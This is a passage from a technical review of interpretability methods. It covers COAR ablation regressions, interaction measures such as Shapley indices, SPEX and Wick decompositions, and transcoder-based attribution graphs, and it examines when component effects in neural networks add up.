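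The main tests used three image classifiers, two ResNets and a ViT. The ResNets are convolutional networks whose components are filters, small grids of parameters that a layer slides across the image. The ViT is a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens. The CIFAR-10 dataset has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet has photographs in a thousand.

| Network | Data | Components | Share ablated per run | Runs |
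|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

The output is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the network classifies the image correctly.

### How accurate the predictions are

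On ResNet-18, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.74. It fell to 0.70 when Shah and colleagues tested the same scores on subsets with 12.5% of the filters, and to 0.68 with 15%. On ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.65, even though each run removed 1,136 filters at once. A correlation of 0.65 means the sum accounts for about 42% of the variance across random subsets.

COAR also worked on language models. For GPT-2, the components were 64,512 vectors of parameters, and the output was the average margin of the correct next token in a short story. For Phi-2, the components were 55,552 blocks of ten such vectors, and the task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Shah and colleagues fitted the scores for both models with 2.5% of the components ablated.

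| Share ablated in the test | GPT-2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.58 |

For comparison, Shah and colleagues added up four other kinds of scores on the image classifiers: the exact effect of ablating each component alone (leave-one-out), a gradient estimate of that effect, and two adaptations of Integrated Gradients to internal components. COAR did better than all four on every network and for every fraction of components they ablated. On ResNet-50, leave-one-out was the best of the four, with a correlation of 0.34 compared with COAR's 0.65.

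The leave-one-out result is evidence against additivity. If the filters' effects added up, the exact effect of removing each one alone would predict the outcome of removing any subset almost perfectly. The figure of 0.34 shows that a filter's effect in the intact network is a poor guide to its effect when a thousand others are missing. COAR still did better on ResNet-50 with a fifth of its runs. That is 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,720 that leave-one-out requires, so extra computation does not explain its advantage.

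COAR's correlations probably understate how well the best possible sum would do, because the fitted scores contain errors. COAR used about 22 runs per score for ResNet-18, but only 4.4 for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for Phi-2. Using a fifth of the runs on CIFAR-10 lowered the correlation from 0.70 to 0.65. The correlation reached only 0.85 on a fully connected network with one layer of neurons. If that network contains no other non-linear step, its neurons' contributions to each logit add exactly. The shortfall would then come from errors in the scores or from the margin, since the runner-up class can change.

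A correlation can overstate how well the sum predicts, because it would stay the same if every removal did twice the predicted damage. The regression gets the average size of the damage right for the share of components used in the fit, but a high correlation at another share doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right there.

### Why a linear fit can succeed in a non-linear network

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious in advance why a sum of fixed scores should work in networks with so many interactions. Part of the answer lies in what the regression estimates. Suppose that each run ablates every component independently with probability p, and that components interact only in pairs. Let e_i be the effect of ablating component i in the intact network, and I_ij its interaction with component j, as defined in the first section. With enough runs, the fitted score differs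 from e_i in the same way as in the random-subset test of Kramár and colleagues:

s_i = e_i + p × (sum of I_ij over all other components j).

COAR's score for component i is the average effect of removing it from many randomly damaged networks. Leave-one-out measures only e_i, the effect of removing it from the intact network. In a network with 22,720 filters, thousands of tiny interactions can add up to more than e_i, and COAR's regression includes their average in the score. This may be why COAR does much better than leave-one-out.

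The formula also implies that a score depends on how much of the network is ablated in the runs used to fit it. Shah and colleagues fitted scores for ResNet-50 twice, once with 5% of the filters ablated and once with 10%. The 5% scores better predicted the effects of small ablations, while the 10% scores were better for large ones.

The OR unit from the first section shows what a linear fit leaves out. If each input is missing half the time, the unit's four states are equally likely, and the best linear fit is

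output = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b.

The predictions for zero, one and two inputs are 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, while the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. The correlation is 0.82, which seems high for a unit whose inputs are completely redundant. As with Integrated Gradients, the AND unit gets the same two scores and only the constant changes, to −0.25, so the scores give no information about the interaction.

The result changes a lot if the runs remove each input only 5% of the time, as in the tests on ResNet-50 and the ViT.

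| Unit | Chance of removing each input | Score of each input | Predicted fall if both are removed | Actual fall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.82 |
| OR | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| AND | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.82 |
| AND | 5% | 0.95 | 1.90 | 1 | 0.99 |

At 5%, both inputs of the OR unit are missing in only one run in 400. In the other runs the output stays at 1, so the regression gives each input a score close to zero.

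Such an error can be almost invisible in a test on random subsets. Suppose a network's output is the sum of an OR unit and a third component whose removal always lowers the output by 1. If each component is removed independently in 5% of runs, the third component causes about 19 times as much variance as the OR unit, because the OR unit's output falls only when both its inputs are removed. The predictions of a linear fit to the whole network then have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual outputs, but the fit predicts only a tenth of the true fall from removing both inputs of the OR unit.

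Larger redundant groups are even harder to detect. If each run removes 5% of the components, one run in 8,000 removes a given set of three, and one in 160,000 removes a given set of four. ResNet-50 was tested with only 100,000 runs. About one run in 200 trillion would remove all eleven Name Mover and Backup Name Mover Heads.

COAR's results are good evidence that the sum is a useful guide to which random subsets of components will hurt a given prediction most when removed. They don't show what happens when someone removes a group of components because they do the same job, since the test almost never includes such a group. Removing a larger random share of the components would include redundant groups more often, but it would also damage the network more, and the network might no longer behave like the original. Ablating 15% of the components already lowered the ResNets' accuracy significantly,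 though not the ViT's.

The size of each change matters too. When Shah and colleagues halved the activations of the chosen filters in ResNet-18 instead of zeroing them, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares between 1% and 40%. This result is expected if smaller changes keep the network closer to linear.

### Using the scores to edit a network

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose which components to remove. They fitted scores for a few target examples, where they wanted to change the network's behaviour, and for reference examples, where they wanted to preserve it. For each component, they divided the difference between its average scores on the two groups by the standard error of that difference. They ablated the components with the most negative values to improve performance on the targets, and those with the most positive values to worsen it.

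| Goal | Components ablated | Accuracy on the targets before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% | 20% |
| Tell land birds from waterbirds when the background misleads | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Recognise blond hair in men, who are rarely blond in the training data | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in the training data as a trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% |
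| Ignore misleading words pasted onto a picture | 300 | 51% | 89% |

Most of these edits barely changed overall accuracy, though the blond-hair edit lowered it by 5%. In another test, ablating three filters of ResNet-50 changed a wrong prediction of "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, one at a time, with a median drop of 0.2% in accuracy on the training set.

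These edits remove deliberately chosen sets of components, so they test more than random ablation does. But an edit can succeed even if the effects do not add up, as long as removing the chosen components moves the output in the right direction. In several cases, Shah and colleagues used separate validation images to decide how many components to ablate. The edits also provide little evidence about redundancy, because redundant components tend to get low scores and the procedure would not select them.

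### Linear fits for attention heads

Two studies from 2026 apply similar ideas to larger language models. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters for the attention heads that matter most for a skill such as arithmetic or writing code. Like COAR, their method zeroes random sets of components and fits a linear model to the results, but this linear model predicts the language model's accuracy on a whole set of questions. They fit it with Lasso regression, which penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero.

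The penalty makes sense if only a few heads matter. The theory of compressed sensing suggests that the number of runs needed can then grow in proportion to k log(N/k), where k is the number of important heads and N the total. For five heads out of 1,024, this is about 27, up to a constant factor. Removing the heads one at a time would take 1,024 runs, and repeating the search after each selection would take about five times as many. Bair and colleagues report that their method does about as well as such searches with up to 50 times fewer runs. Zeroing as few as five of the heads it found lowered performance on the target task by up to 60% but left performance on unrelated tasks nearly unchanged.

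Bair and colleagues assume additivity only for the few heads that matter to a task, and treat all interactions as noise. They take the method's success as support for this assumption, but the method only has to rank the right heads at the top, which it can do even when the sum of their individual effects is far from their joint effect. The heads also depend on the rest of the network. When Bair and colleagues kept the heads for one task and removed most of the others, the model did poorly on that task.

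Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied how irrelevant words in a prompt become more likely in a model's output. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", "Tokyo" becomes more likely, although the answer is "Beijing". For each of 19 kinds of relation, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads whose removal undoes this effect, and they found many of the same heads for different relations. They report that the effects of these shared heads and of the remaining, more specialised heads roughly add up, though they warn against reading this as a strict linear decomposition.

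Another of their results is harder to explain with a simple sum. They used a search over all relations to rank the heads, then measured how much of the lost preference for the right answer came back when they removed the top 20, 40 or 80. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the results were 0.207, 0.724 and 1.464. The second 20 heads added 2.5 times as much as the first 20. If effects added and the ranking put the strongest heads first, each further group of 20 would add less than the one before. But the search scored heads while removing them in combination, so the ranking may not match their separate effects, and these results don't prove that the heads interact.

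### Replacing the sum with a more flexible model

COAR's predictions get worse when the test removes a different share of components than was removed during fitting, so Shah and colleagues suggest trying non-linear models of the ablation results. For input features rather than components, *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that a model with interactions reproduced a language model's outputs 20% more faithfully than scores without interactions.

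An abstract on the website of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, describes an extension of COAR that replaces the linear regression with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). This small network learns a separate one-variable curve for each connection and adds the results at each node. The researchers fit the KAN to the ablation data for one input, then approximate it with an explicit formula whose mixed derivatives measure the interactions. For the OR unit, the formula could be a + b − ab. Its mixed derivative is −1, which shows the interaction that the linear fit missed.

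According to the abstract, which gives no figures, the KAN predicted more accurately than the linear version in preliminary tests on image classifiers and also recovered interactions among several components. A KAN can also learn only from the combinations in its data. If each component is removed independently with a probability of 5%, 100,000 runs include about 250 in which both members of a given pair are missing, but only about 12 in which all three members of a given trio are.

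## How can interactions be measured when there are so many?

Fitting a flexible model to random ablations reveals only the interactions that those ablations happen to trigger. A researcher could instead measure interactions directly, because the interaction among any set of components is exactly defined, but the number of sets makes this difficult.

### The full expansion and its cost

Let E(T) be the fall in the metric when a researcher ablates every component in the set T. For a pair, the interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. For three components, it is

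I(A,B,C) = E(A,B,C) − E(A,B) − E(A,C) − E(B,C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C),

and for a set S of any size,

I(S) = sum over non-empty subsets R of S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × E(R),

where |S| is the number of components in S. Mathematicians call this alternating sum inclusion and exclusion. If I(A) = E(A) for a single component, the effect of any combined ablation is exactly

E(T) = sum of I(S) over all non-empty subsets S of T.

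An example is the unit (a AND b) OR (c AND d), whose four inputs escaped both noising and denoising.

| Sets | Number of sets | Interaction of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs from the same AND | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs from different ANDs | 4 | +1 | +4 |
| Triples | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| All four inputs | 1 | +1 | +1 |

The totals sum to 1, the true joint effect. Stopping at pairs would give 4, so a partial expansion can be worse than none.

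The number of interactions rises steeply with their order.

| Order | GPT-2 small, 144 heads | Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Triples | 487,344 | 178 million |
| Sets of four | 17 million | 46 billion |

Measuring all the pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,441 runs per prompt, including the single ablations and the intact run. This is feasible for such a small model, but going far beyond pairs is not. Higher-order interactions also have larger errors, because an interaction among k components combines the results of 2^k runs. If the runs have independent errors of equal size, the error of a pair interaction is twice that of one run, and that of a five-way interaction is 5.7 times as large.

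### Shapley values and interaction indices

Shapley values avoid the long list by dividing the interactions among the components. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a way to share the winnings of a game among its players. For n components, the value of component i is

φ_i = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [E(S with i) − E(S)].

This is the average effect of removing i when all the components are removed one at a time in random order. It is the only formula that satisfies four axioms:

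- The values sum to the joint effect of removing everything.
- Components with interchangeable roles get equal values.
- A component that never makes a difference gets zero.
- The values for the sum of two metrics are the sums of the values for each.

In terms of the expansion, φ_i is the sum of I(S)/|S| over all sets S that contain i, so each interaction is split equally among its members. Every input of the AND and OR units therefore gets ½, as with Integrated Gradients, and the interactions can't be recovered from these values alone.

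A component's Shapley value can be 0 even when ablating it changes the metric. If ablating A lowers the metric by 1 while B is intact and raises it by 1 once B is ablated, the two effects average to 0.

Shapley interaction indices give scores to sets as well. The Shapley–Taylor index, for example, keeps every interaction below a chosen order and divides each higher one equally among its subsets of that order. For the unit (a AND b) OR (c AND d) and an order of two, it gives a score of −½ to a pair from the same AND and +½ to a pair from different ANDs. The signs match the roles of the inputs, since a and b are both required for their AND, while a and c belong to ANDs that can replace each other. The plain pair interaction of a and b is 0 because ablating a, b or both in the intact unit doesn't change its output.

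Calculating these indices exactly takes 2^n runs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) puts the practical limit of existing methods at about 20 inputs. Sampling random orders gives estimates of Shapley values for larger sets, but these values are not designed to predict the effects of partial ablations. According to *ProxySPEX*, their sum can predict a model's output under random ablations less accurately than a constant.

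### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee introduced in 2020, are a counterpart based on gradients. An input's Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of all the inputs, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time. For two different inputs i and j, this gives

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

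A similar formula covers each input with itself, and all the scores together sum to F(x) − F(x′).

With (0, 0) as the baseline, Γ_ab + Γ_ba is about +0.35 for the AND unit and −0.35 for the OR unit, so the method distinguishes two units that have identical Integrated Gradients scores. The signs are opposite to those for ablation because the path adds the inputs instead of removing them. These values are for slightly smoothed versions of the units, since the second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

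The method needs about one extra backward pass per input at each point on the path. It scores only pairs, so it spreads an interaction among three inputs over several pair scores. It can also miss an interaction between two inputs if their mixed derivative is positive on one part of the path and negative on another.

### Interaction relative to typical inputs

Every interaction depends on what replaces the ablated activation. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, 2023) makes this dependence explicit by defining interaction relative to a distribution of inputs. It extends the Wick and cumulant decompositions, which apply to products, to arbitrary functions.

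Suppose f depends on two quantities, which have the values x₀ and y₀ on the prompt under study. The generalised Wick decomposition splits f(x₀, y₀) into the average of f, what x₀ adds when y is typical, what y₀ adds when x is typical, and a remainder, which is the interaction. For f(x, y) = xy, the interaction is

(x₀ − E[X]) (y₀ − E[Y]) − Cov(X, Y),

where E[X] and E[Y] are averages over the distribution and Cov(X, Y) is the covariance, which measures how far x and y tend to be high together.

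Let the averages be 2 and 3, the covariance 1, and the values on this prompt 3 and 5. The output of 15 then splits into

- 7 for the average of xy,
- 3 for x₀,
- 4 for y₀,
- 1 for the interaction.

If x and y were independent, the average would be 6 and the interaction 2. A covariance of 1 lowers the interaction because x and y tend to rise together in this distribution, so part of their joint rise is expected.

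The cumulant decomposition applies the same idea to averages over prompts. Its two-variable interaction is

K = average of f with x and y from the same prompt − average of f with x and y from different prompts.

To measure K for two heads, a researcher would replace both outputs with values from one other prompt, then with values from two unrelated prompts, one for each head, and compare the averages. For f = xy, K is the covariance, so it is zero if x and y vary independently, even though they interact in f. K would miss this interaction, but the Wick version would detect it on any prompt where both values are unusual.

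The number of terms still grows with the number of variables in both versions. The Wick decomposition has one term for each subset of the variables, or 32 for five variables. The cumulant decomposition has one for each way of dividing the variables into groups, or 52 for five variables. MacLeod and colleagues prove properties of the decompositions but do not measure any model.

In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris suggest that if the method finds an interaction on new data that never appeared on well-supervised data, the model might be handling the new data in a qualitatively different way. They also describe a much faster check, which is to ablate a whole group of components and compare the result with the sum of the single effects. This takes only one run beyond the single ablations. A mismatch proves that the group contains interactions but doesn't locate them, and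 a match may only mean that the interactions cancel. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the two values nearly match, despite strong interactions between some of the heads.

### Recovering a few large interactions

If most interactions are close to zero, a researcher can find the large ones without testing every set. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX (Spectral Explainer) to do this and tested it on the words or sentences of a prompt. The method also works for components.

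SPEX rewrites the output as a Fourier expansion over ablation patterns:

output = sum over sets T of F(T) × (+1 if the pattern ablates an even number of T's members, −1 if odd).

For the AND unit, all four coefficients are 0.25. For the OR unit, the constant is 0.75, the coefficients of a and b are 0.25, and the pair's coefficient is −0.25. The single inputs have the same coefficients in both units, as in a linear fit, but the pair's coefficient has the opposite sign. Kang and colleagues prefer this expansion to inclusion and exclusion because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficients.

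The search works as follows:

1. Choose 256 ablation patterns with a particular structure and run the model on each. A Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of many sets.
2. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
3. Repeat the runs with certain inputs flipped from ablated to intact or the reverse. A large coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped inputs.
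4. Work out which set it is from the pattern of sign changes.
5. Subtract the coefficient wherever it contributes, including in two other groupings of the sets, and look for further ones until no more appear.

Flipping one input at a time would identify the set in step 4 directly, but would take 100 flips for 100 inputs. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code from telecommunications, which identifies a set of up to five inputs from about 35 flips and tolerates some wrong signs if the set has fewer than five. For 100 inputs, the search takes about 20,000 runs, although there are 79 million possible sets of up to five. Kang and colleagues found that, on inputs too long for the older interaction indices, SPEX predicted the outputs of random ablations up to 20% more accurately than methods that give each input a single score.

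ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It also assumes that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among subsets of the same inputs. It fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs under random ablations, then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. Keeping about 200 coefficients loses little accuracy. Decision trees suit this assumption because they add one input at a time, so a pair is easier to find if one of its members matters by itself.

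The assumption held in tests on 20 examples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task. When the researchers dropped one member from a strong interaction, the remaining set was also among the strongest in more than 80% of cases on average. The trees did badly in a simulation with strong five-way interactions but none among fewer members.

Both methods can also miss redundancy in large groups. If any one of eleven components can do the whole job alone, the expansion has 2,047 coefficients besides the constant, each only 1/2,048 in size. Removing all eleven would abolish the behaviour, but the group violates the assumption that a few large interactions matter. Random patterns that ablate each component with probability one half would remove the whole group only about twice in 5,000 runs.

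### Interactions between attention heads

*ProxySPEX* applied its method to Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about US history. It took three layers at a time, with 96 heads in all, and measured accuracy on 120 questions for 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. It then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep, and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions. These models did better than those chosen with a linear fit and better than the best of 5,000 random selections.

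In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that interactions mattered little in the first three layers, which they describe as mostly linear. Interactions mattered much more in the last three layers, where most were between heads in the same layer.

This pattern partly reflects the experimental set-up. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can interact only through later steps. But after zeroing some of a layer's heads, the researchers scaled up the rest to compensate. Zeroing 16 of the 32 heads, for example, doubled the output of the other 16. Each removal therefore changed the contribution of every remaining head in the layer, which creates an interaction. Accuracy can also create interactions because it scores each answer as either right or wrong.

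The experiment removed half of the heads on average, so it measured interactions in heavily damaged layers, which may differ from interactions in an otherwise intact model. Measuring only the pairwise interactions exactly in the otherwise intact model would have taken 4,657 runs, slightly fewer than the 5,000 used. However, the runs used by ProxySPEX also provide information about larger sets of heads.

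### Searching for a set

A researcher who wants to know which components to change together may not need to know the individual interactions. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, search for the set of at most S components whose joint patch has the largest effect. They apply this mainly to gender bias, where the effect ℓ is the proportional change in a ratio of two probabilities. Their procedure replaces the yes-or-no choice for each component with a sliding scale:

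1. Give component i a mask value m_i between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and blend its current activation with its value from the second prompt in that proportion.
2. Use gradient descent on the mask values to minimise 1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ × sum of m_i + λ₂ × sum of m_i(1 − m_i).
3. Raise λ₁ and λ₂ gradually. The first penalty favours small sets, and the second pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.
4. After each pass through the data, select the components with values above 0.5, and stop when there are no more than S.

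The next table compares the sets found by this search with two others. One contains the heads with the largest single effects. The other comes from a greedy search, which adds whichever head helps most given those already chosen. WinoGender and WinoBias are collections of prompts about occupations and pronouns.

| Model and prompts | Share of heads | Largest single effects | Mask search | Greedy search |
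|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 10% | 0.191 | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 40% | 0.205 | 0.233 | 0.237 |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoBias | 10% | 0.523 | 0.546 | not run |
| GPT-2 XL, WinoBias | 40% | 0.539 | 0.576 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 10% | 0.450 | 0.366 | not run |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | 40% | 0.366 | 2.449 | not run |

The mask search is nearly as good as the greedy search and far faster. On GPT-2 medium with WinoGender, it took 1.6 minutes, compared with 2.8 minutes for ranking single effects and about six hours for the greedy search. In Yan and colleagues' results, the mask search does not beat single effects for 10% of Llama's heads, although they state that it does so for every model and set size.

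The gains for heads in the GPT-2 models are modest, which suggests that the heads' effects are nearly additive on these prompts. Yan and colleagues also measured pairs of heads in three layers of GPT-2 small. The joint effects differed from the sums of the individual effects by at most about 0.005, compared with an effect of 0.12 for the best sets of heads in that model. For pairs of whole MLP layers on another set of prompts, the differences ranged from about −37 to +11.

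The search made much more difference for individual coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, which Yan and colleagues call neurons. With up to 10% of these neurons in GPT-2 small, it reached an effect of 1,320, compared with 127 for choosing the neurons with the largest single effects. The effect grew roughly exponentially with the number of neurons. A ratio of probabilities would grow this way even if the neurons' effects on the logits simply added, though Yan and colleagues describe the growth as a surprising non-linearity. On a logarithmic scale, the two results are about 7.2 and 4.9, so the search still helps, but its advantage on this scale is less than tenfold.

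Vig and colleagues, who built this set of prompts, had found an effect of only 112.3 from changing all the components at once. The search can find a set with a larger effect because it leaves out neurons whose effects go in the opposite direction. The set with the largest effect is therefore not necessarily the one that produces the model's normal behaviour.

The search returns a set of components without showing which ones depend on one another. It may also stop at a set that is only locally optimal, and miss components that help only in a combination it never tries. But it can leave few enough components to make the exact expansion practical. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, so a researcher could measure every interaction among them in 1,024 runs. Conditional co-ablation is more direct for someone who already knows one important group and wants to find its backups.

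### Labelling connections as gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) replaces sizes with labels. It describes circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and additive gates, which it calls ADDER gates. Noising and denoising together distinguish all three:

| Effect of noising | Effect of denoising | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | Additive |

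Whether a gate is labelled AND, OR or additive determines which of its inputs a circuit has to include. A faithful circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself, so it needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate. Removing a complete circuit abolishes the behaviour, so the circuit must include every input of an OR gate but only one input of an AND gate. Both kinds of circuit need every input of an additive gate. For instance, if a main head and its backup form an OR gate, a circuit with only the main head can pass a faithfulness test, but it is not complete because removing it leaves the backup in place.

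Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections both ways takes about 65,000 patched runs per prompt, but the two tests do not show which connections belong to the same gate. They would also leave all four inputs of (a AND b) OR (c AND d) unlabelled.

Real components often don't fit clearly into one of the three gate types: AND, OR and additive. On the IOI task, the S-Inhibition Head L8H6 looks like an AND input, since only noising detects it. Both tests detect the Name Mover Head L9H9, but its denoising effect is almost nine times its noising effect, so whether it counts as OR or additive depends on the threshold. For L9H6, the two effects have opposite signs, which matches none of the three gates.

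### Can a person use a list of interactions?

Two hundred coefficients are few compared with the number of possible sets, but they are still a lot for a person to read. Kang and colleagues warn that working through interactions by hand can be slow, and ProxySPEX acknowledges that interactions are harder to understand than single scores.

The length of the list also depends on the expansion. If an output requires five components at once, an expansion in terms of which components are present has one term. An expansion in terms of which components are missing has 31 terms besides the constant. The Fourier expansion has 32 terms in all, each with a coefficient of 1/32. A researcher can convert one expansion into another exactly, so it makes sense to search with the Fourier version and report whichever version is shortest.

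Tests against human judgement have so far covered which parts of the input belong together, but not how they combine. Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering questions that require facts from several articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) still describes a "persistent semantic gap", because the human annotations were a flat list while SPEX returns logical combinations.

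An interaction is more useful when it suggests an experiment. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Scores for individual words pointed to the two occurrences of "trolley", but Butler and colleagues report that replacing these with synonyms made little difference. SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Replacing all four words with synonyms almost eliminated the errors.

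This result fits the idea that the combination of words led the model to associate the prompt with the original puzzle. Confirming the interaction would also require replacing only "pulling" and "lever", since those two words might account for the whole improvement.

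## Can the network be restated so that effects do add?

Some researchers restate a network's computation on a prompt instead of measuring its many interactions. In the restated version, non-linearity remains only in a few known places, and everything between them is a plain sum. Components can still interact, but only in those places, where a researcher can see which contributions combine.

### Replacing the MLP layers

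MLP layers are hard to restate so that effects add, because one component's influence on a later one may pass through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated concepts.

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to produce the same output from the same input. It has many more units than the layer, called features. Training penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word. Each feature's output is a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so the activation function is the only non-linear step between the feature's input and its output.

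Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to later MLP layers:

activations at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

substitute output of layer ℓ = sum over layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec,k→ℓ × (activations at layer k).

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the W's are learned matrices. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

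A cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers, gives a shorter explanation than a separate transcoder for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. But in the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

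### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how active features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues had already built such graphs from ordinary transcoders. With a cross-layer transcoder, the procedure is:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its residual stream, MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation scales.
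2. Compute every feature's activation at every token position, and keep the active features.
3. Subtract the features' combined output from the real MLP output at each layer and position. Add the difference back as a constant, called an error term.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their saved values, so that every path from one feature to the next is linear.
5. For each active feature, backpropagate from its input to all earlier features, token embeddings and error terms, without passing through any MLP layer. This gives a weight for each source.
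6. Multiply each weight by the source's activation to get its contribution, which becomes an edge in the graph.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for the logits of the likely next tokens, then remove the nodes and edges with little influence on them.

Before step 7 removes anything, the restated model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. The input to any feature t is also an exact sum,

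input to t = sum over earlier sources s of a_s × w_s→t,

where a_s is the activation of source s and w_s→t is its weight. For tokens and error terms, a_s is 1. The weights include the frozen attention patterns, so they change from prompt to prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues applied this to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three paths in the graph start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then through features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, possibly because it works mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed.

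### Exact sums and thresholds

Suppose features A and B both feed a later feature C, which has a threshold of 1.5.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution to C's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature B | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Token embeddings | | | 0.3 |
| Error terms | | | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.4 |

The total is above the threshold, so C's activation is 2.4. On this prompt, A supplied exactly 1.0 of the 2.4 and B supplied exactly 1.2, but a researcher cannot use these contributions to predict what happens if A or B is ablated.

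| Ablated | C's input | C's activation | Fall in C's activation | Contribution removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The separate effects on C sum to 4.8, twice the joint effect, as in the AND unit. C's input still falls by exactly the contribution removed, so the whole interaction arises at C's threshold. To calculate the joint effect, one needs to know the threshold as well as the contributions.

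Because of the threshold, features outside the graph can also matter. If A was keeping a fourth feature below its threshold, ablating A could switch that feature on, even though a graph of active features would not include it. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar arrangement in Haiku, where features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. They found it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

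Additive inputs restrict what a single feature can detect. Suppose a feature's input is one number that depends on the first digit of an addition plus another that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two inputs are both above the feature's threshold, at least one of the last two must be as well. A feature that responds to every sum of 5 must therefore also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

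A model therefore needs an intermediate step to add numbers. In Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found features that work like entries in a lookup table. For 36 + 59, one group of these features responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. This turns an interaction between the two numbers into a feature with its own activation. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same because other features carry the approximate size of the sum.

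### What the replacement costs

The substitute does not reproduce the MLP layers perfectly. The table gives the results for the largest cross-layer transcoders.

| Model | Features | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

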